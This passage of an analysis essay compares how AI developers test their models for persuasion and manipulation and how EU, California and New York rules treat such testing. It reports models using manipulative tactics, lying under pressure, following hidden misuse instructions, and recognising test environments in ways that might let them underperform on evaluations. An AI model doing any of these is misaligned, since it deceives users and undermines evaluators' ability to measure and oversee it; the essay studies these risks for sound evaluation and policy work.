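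Google acknowledges that someone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove any safeguard trained into it, and the case for worst-case testing starts there. The recommended security level, Level 2+, isn't meant to stop a determined state from stealing the weights, and states run some of the largest influence campaigns. A developer that accepts this level therefore has good reason to test what a state could do with stolen weights, which would mean training the model to persuade as well as instructing it to.

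In its framework's discussion of AI research, Google similarly notes that other actors may put far more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, so evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because few groups would work harder on that than Google does. That exception isn't plausible for manipulation, because some attackers may have better data than the developer.

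Google can also accept more risk if other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. OpenAI used this marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss.

### The Gemini 3 Pro study

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one complete assessment. Google recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot, and the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Google had told the chatbot to persuade people of a particular view and given it manipulative tactics it could use.

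The researchers recorded each person's opinion before and after. They also measured behavior, by asking whether the person would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. They compared the two groups using an odds ratio. Suppose 30 of 100 people who talked to the chatbot signed a petition and 20 of 100 flashcard readers did. The odds of signing are 30/70 and 20/80, so the odds ratio is

(30/70) / (20/80) ≈ 1.7.

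A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards.

Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, both when told to persuade and when a simulated user asked for help with a decision. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two models in how far they changed people's opinions or behavior. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not come near the alert threshold, at which it would check more closely whether the model had reached the critical level.

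"No significant difference" is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the study was small. Suppose half of the 421 people talked to each model and their final opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. The formula for sample size then gives the smallest difference that the study had an 80% chance of detecting:

δ ≈ √(2 × 7.84 × 625 / 210) ≈ 6.8 points.

Adjusting for people's starting opinions would lower this figure somewhat. The calculation is only a rough guide because Google compared odds ratios instead of averages, but the study would probably have missed a gap like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. It is better evidence against a dramatic increase in manipulativeness from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro than it is for the two being equal.

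Google didn't publish the alert threshold as a number, so readers can see that the model did better than the flashcards, but not how far below the threshold it remained. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that a reader should be able to follow a safety report from the measured behavior to the safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Without the number, a reader can't follow the first of these steps.

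Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development and published the results for the final one. Outside testers worked with a similar, earlier version. They sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and few of its replies were overtly harmful. Google treated these results as still valid because it judged that the final version was not materially more capable. Capability isn't quite the right standard here, because the outside testers measured how often the model gave harmful replies, and another round of post-training can change that without making the model more capable. FAR.AI later found the released model willing to argue for almost any harmful cause at its low reasoning setting. The two tests used different requests, so the contrast doesn't prove that the model changed, but it does show how much a model's apparent safety can depend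 on the requests used to test it.

### From one study to nine

A March 2026 paper by Akbulut and colleagues greatly expanded this program. Its nine studies involved more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, according to King. They covered health as well as public policy and investment. The model was least effective on health, where it tried to change which dietary supplements people preferred. Success in one field didn't predict success in another, so a developer can't test a model on public policy alone and assume that the result holds for investment or health.

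Google has released the materials other groups would need to run the same experiments. So far these cover text conversations, and the company plans to extend them to sound, images, video and models that can act on their own. It is also looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

The tests have since become a regular part of Google's releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that in one-to-one conversations, the model had some influence on people's beliefs and behavior but stayed below the alert threshold. The company adds that its tests may not bring out everything the model can do, and that attackers could operate on a much larger scale. In separate tests, the model could correctly tell when it was in a testing environment. If it can also do so in a persuasion study, it might persuade less than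 it can. In the Argon report, Google gave test recognition and deliberate underperformance their own heading under chemical and biological weapons, but not under manipulation.

### OpenAI before and after April 2025

OpenAI used to do something close to what Bowen and colleagues recommend. Persuasion was one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. The company rated each risk on a scale from low to critical, both before and after mitigations, and could release a model only if every rating after mitigations was medium or lower.

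On the persuasion scale, a medium rating meant a model could write about as persuasively as an ordinary news article, and a critical rating meant it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. The December 2024 system card for o1 gave persuasion results for versions before and after mitigations and rated the risk as medium. The tests included MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and a comparison with arguments people had posted on ChangeMyView.

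OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April 2025 because it didn't fit the company's new definition of severe harm. Five months later, Google added much the same risk to its own framework. Both companies think that manipulation works slowly and that society can respond. Google took that as a reason for moderate security, while OpenAI took a similar view as a reason to deal with the risk outside its framework.

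Google's choice to keep testing is better than relying on monitoring, as OpenAI now does, if a developer is unsure how dangerous manipulation is. A company that keeps testing will notice if a model suddenly becomes much more persuasive, even if it never has to act on the result. Monitoring can show how people misuse the released model, but not what a version without refusals could do.

Outside researchers have since filled part of the gap. Costello and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, but they had access only to released versions. Unless outside researchers alter a model, as FAR.AI did by fine-tuning GPT-4o, only OpenAI can test a version without refusals.

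### xAI's word game

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats manipulation as one of three dangerous abilities, alongside weapons and hacking. Its only test of that ability is MakeMeSay, the codeword game. Grok has up to 15 turns, may not use the word itself and loses if the other model guesses it. The target was Grok 3 Mini, a small model, with its reasoning turned off.

Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI doesn't report how many games each model played. If each played 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 performs poorly on a simple manipulation test and so poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

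A low score in MakeMeSay is very weak evidence that a model can't persuade people, though a high one might be a warning sign. MakeMeSay tests whether a model can steer a conversation towards a secret word, which takes different skills from arguing about policy. Grok 4.20 was also one of the six models that, as a group, beat the human experts in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

It's also unclear which version xAI tested. The company calls its scores for dangerous abilities "pre-mitigation", meaning before it added safeguards, but also writes that results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. It may have tested the final weights without the surrounding filters, or an earlier checkpoint without refusal training. The difference probably matters little in this game, since few models would refuse to steer someone towards a harmless word, but it would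 matter a lot in a test that asked the model to promote violence.

Grok 4.20 can also run as a team of several agents. xAI tested only the single-agent version for manipulation, although customers can use both.

xAI's tests of behavior are more informative about what users will encounter, and their results are mixed. When pressed to lie, Grok 4.20 contradicted its own stated beliefs 27% of the time, down from 43% for Grok 4. It endorsed users' delusions in 2% of test scenarios, down from 4%. But when hidden instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI calls this a side effect of better instruction following. Anyone who builds a chatbot on Grok can write such instructions, so the model may be both more honest with ordinary users and more useful to propagandists.

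xAI has been inconsistent about the checkpoint in other reports too. For xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company ran every test on a "near-final" checkpoint. It then offered the model to developers with input filters and a fixed reminder of its safety policy at the start of every conversation. Those additions probably made the product safer than the bare checkpoint, but tests of the checkpoint alone can't show by how much. Published scores can also change after release. xAI corrected several results in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publishing it, including those on lying under pressure.

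### Meta and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but set no threshold for persuasion. But Meta did more than most companies to make independent tests possible, because it published both the base and assistant versions of its Llama 3 models. Much of the evidence on how post-training changes predictions and deception comes from outsiders who compared the two versions.

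The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also develops models, takes persuasion more seriously as a severe risk than OpenAI does. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its researchers tested recent models from several companies in seven areas, including persuasion and manipulation. The researchers set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they influenced people effectively, but none crossed it for hacking. This ranking is almost the reverse of OpenAI's priorities because the two laboratories disagree about what to measure. The Shanghai researchers tested whether models can influence people, while OpenAI asks whether that influence could cause a catastrophe.

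### How current practice compares with the three positions

The table sets out the main published tests by developers of their own models.

| Developer and model | Version tested | How testers brought out the ability | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Several versions, including the final one | Instruction to persuade, with a set of manipulative tactics | 610 people, some in a control group, and simulated users | More manipulative tactics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no significant gain in efficacy |
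| Anthropic, Claude Mythos models | Helpful-only version, and in some tests the fully trained one | A campaign to run, with tools for operating accounts | Simulated social media users | Helpful-only Mythos 5.1 near the top score; fully trained Mythos Preview near zero |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Described both as final and as "pre-mitigation" | Rules of a word game | A small Grok model | Won 8% of games |
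| OpenAI, o1 | Before and after mitigations | Several games and writing tasks | Other models and human judges | Medium risk |

Google's practice is closest to what the case for testing the released model recommends, except that Google instructs the model to manipulate. Its tests therefore measure what a malicious customer could get by writing a prompt, as well as what ordinary users will encounter. Refusals probably didn't lower the scores much in the main experiment, because Gemini argued as instructed. They could lower scores a lot if Google tested subjects that its models refuse to discuss.

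Anthropic's campaign test is the only current example in the table that clearly follows the argument for testing a version that does not refuse. However, it measures how a model with fewer refusals influences targets that may not behave like people, since no person takes part. Google does measure influence on people, though with a model that may hold back. A developer could combine the two approaches by testing a helpful-only model on people, using fairly harmless subjects such as investment or public policy. Costello and colleagues have shown that this is feasible with an altered GPT-4o, provided that participants get a correction afterward.

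No developer in the table trained a model to be as persuasive as possible and published the result. OpenAI came closest with its worst-case study of gpt-oss, but that study didn't cover persuasion. No major developer appears to have published persuasion or manipulation results for a base model. Google's 2025 report mentions general capability tests after a pretraining run, but Google uses these to decide whether more testing is necessary, and they don't measure manipulation.

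The gap is understandable, because base models are hard to test in conversation. Still, only the developers of closed models could test whether their own base models are a better starting point for building a persuasive model. Outsiders have to study open models, which may have gone through very different post-training.

### What the European Code asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of the most capable general models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

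Every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It gives particular weight to longer conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. MakeMeSay fits this definition poorly, while Google's conversations with people and Anthropic's simulated campaigns each fit part of it.

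OpenAI is unusual in having signed the Code a few months after it stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework. It may well test for manipulation and report the results to the EU's AI Office. Developers send the Office their full reports but may publish only a summary, or nothing if they don't consider it necessary, so the lack of a public result is weak evidence that a company hasn't run a test.

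Under the Code, signatories should reduce the risk that a test underestimates the model's capabilities, including because the model is sandbagging. Suggested methods include better prompts, more computing time, tools and fine-tuning. The elicitation effort should at least match what realistic attackers could do. Evaluators should also have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

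The testing these provisions require depends on the likely attacker. For a fraudster with an ordinary account, matching the attacker's methods means writing good prompts and trying jailbreaks on the released model. If a state might steal the weights, or if the weights are open, the developer should fine-tune the model on examples of successful persuasion. Instructing the model to use manipulative tactics, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro, would meet the standard for the fraudster but probably not for the state.

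The Code doesn't mention base models specifically. The Commission's guidelines treat the base model, intermediate versions and released model as stages of a single model, starting with the main pretraining run, and the developer must keep that model safe throughout. Signatories also have to run lighter tests at points they choose during development, which could include the end of pretraining but could equally all come later. The phrase "if one exists" leaves another gap, since a company that never makes a helpful-only model has none to hand over, although it would still have reason to make something similar because it must match an attacker's methods.

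A separate part of the AI Act, Article 5, applies to finished products. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Because the ban covers a system's effects on its users, a developer would learn little about compliance from testing a base model. The developer would have to test the released model with its filters, memory and standing instructions.

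### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law doesn't specify which checkpoint to test or how to bring out a model's abilities.

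Most manipulation falls outside its definition of a catastrophic risk. A single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, and involve weapons, loss of control or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. One of those crimes is theft by false pretenses, so a model that swindled people out of more than a billion dollars on its own could qualify. A campaign to keep voters at home would not qualify, no matter how many people it reached.

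The law may matter more for the promises companies make voluntarily. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework after the law took effect, it would probably have had to explain the decision publicly, which it did anyway. It is less clear whether California could act against a company that ignored a promise about manipulation, because the framework the law requires concerns catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

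New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also concentrates on mass casualties and very large financial losses. It doesn't require developers to test any version of a model for persuasion.
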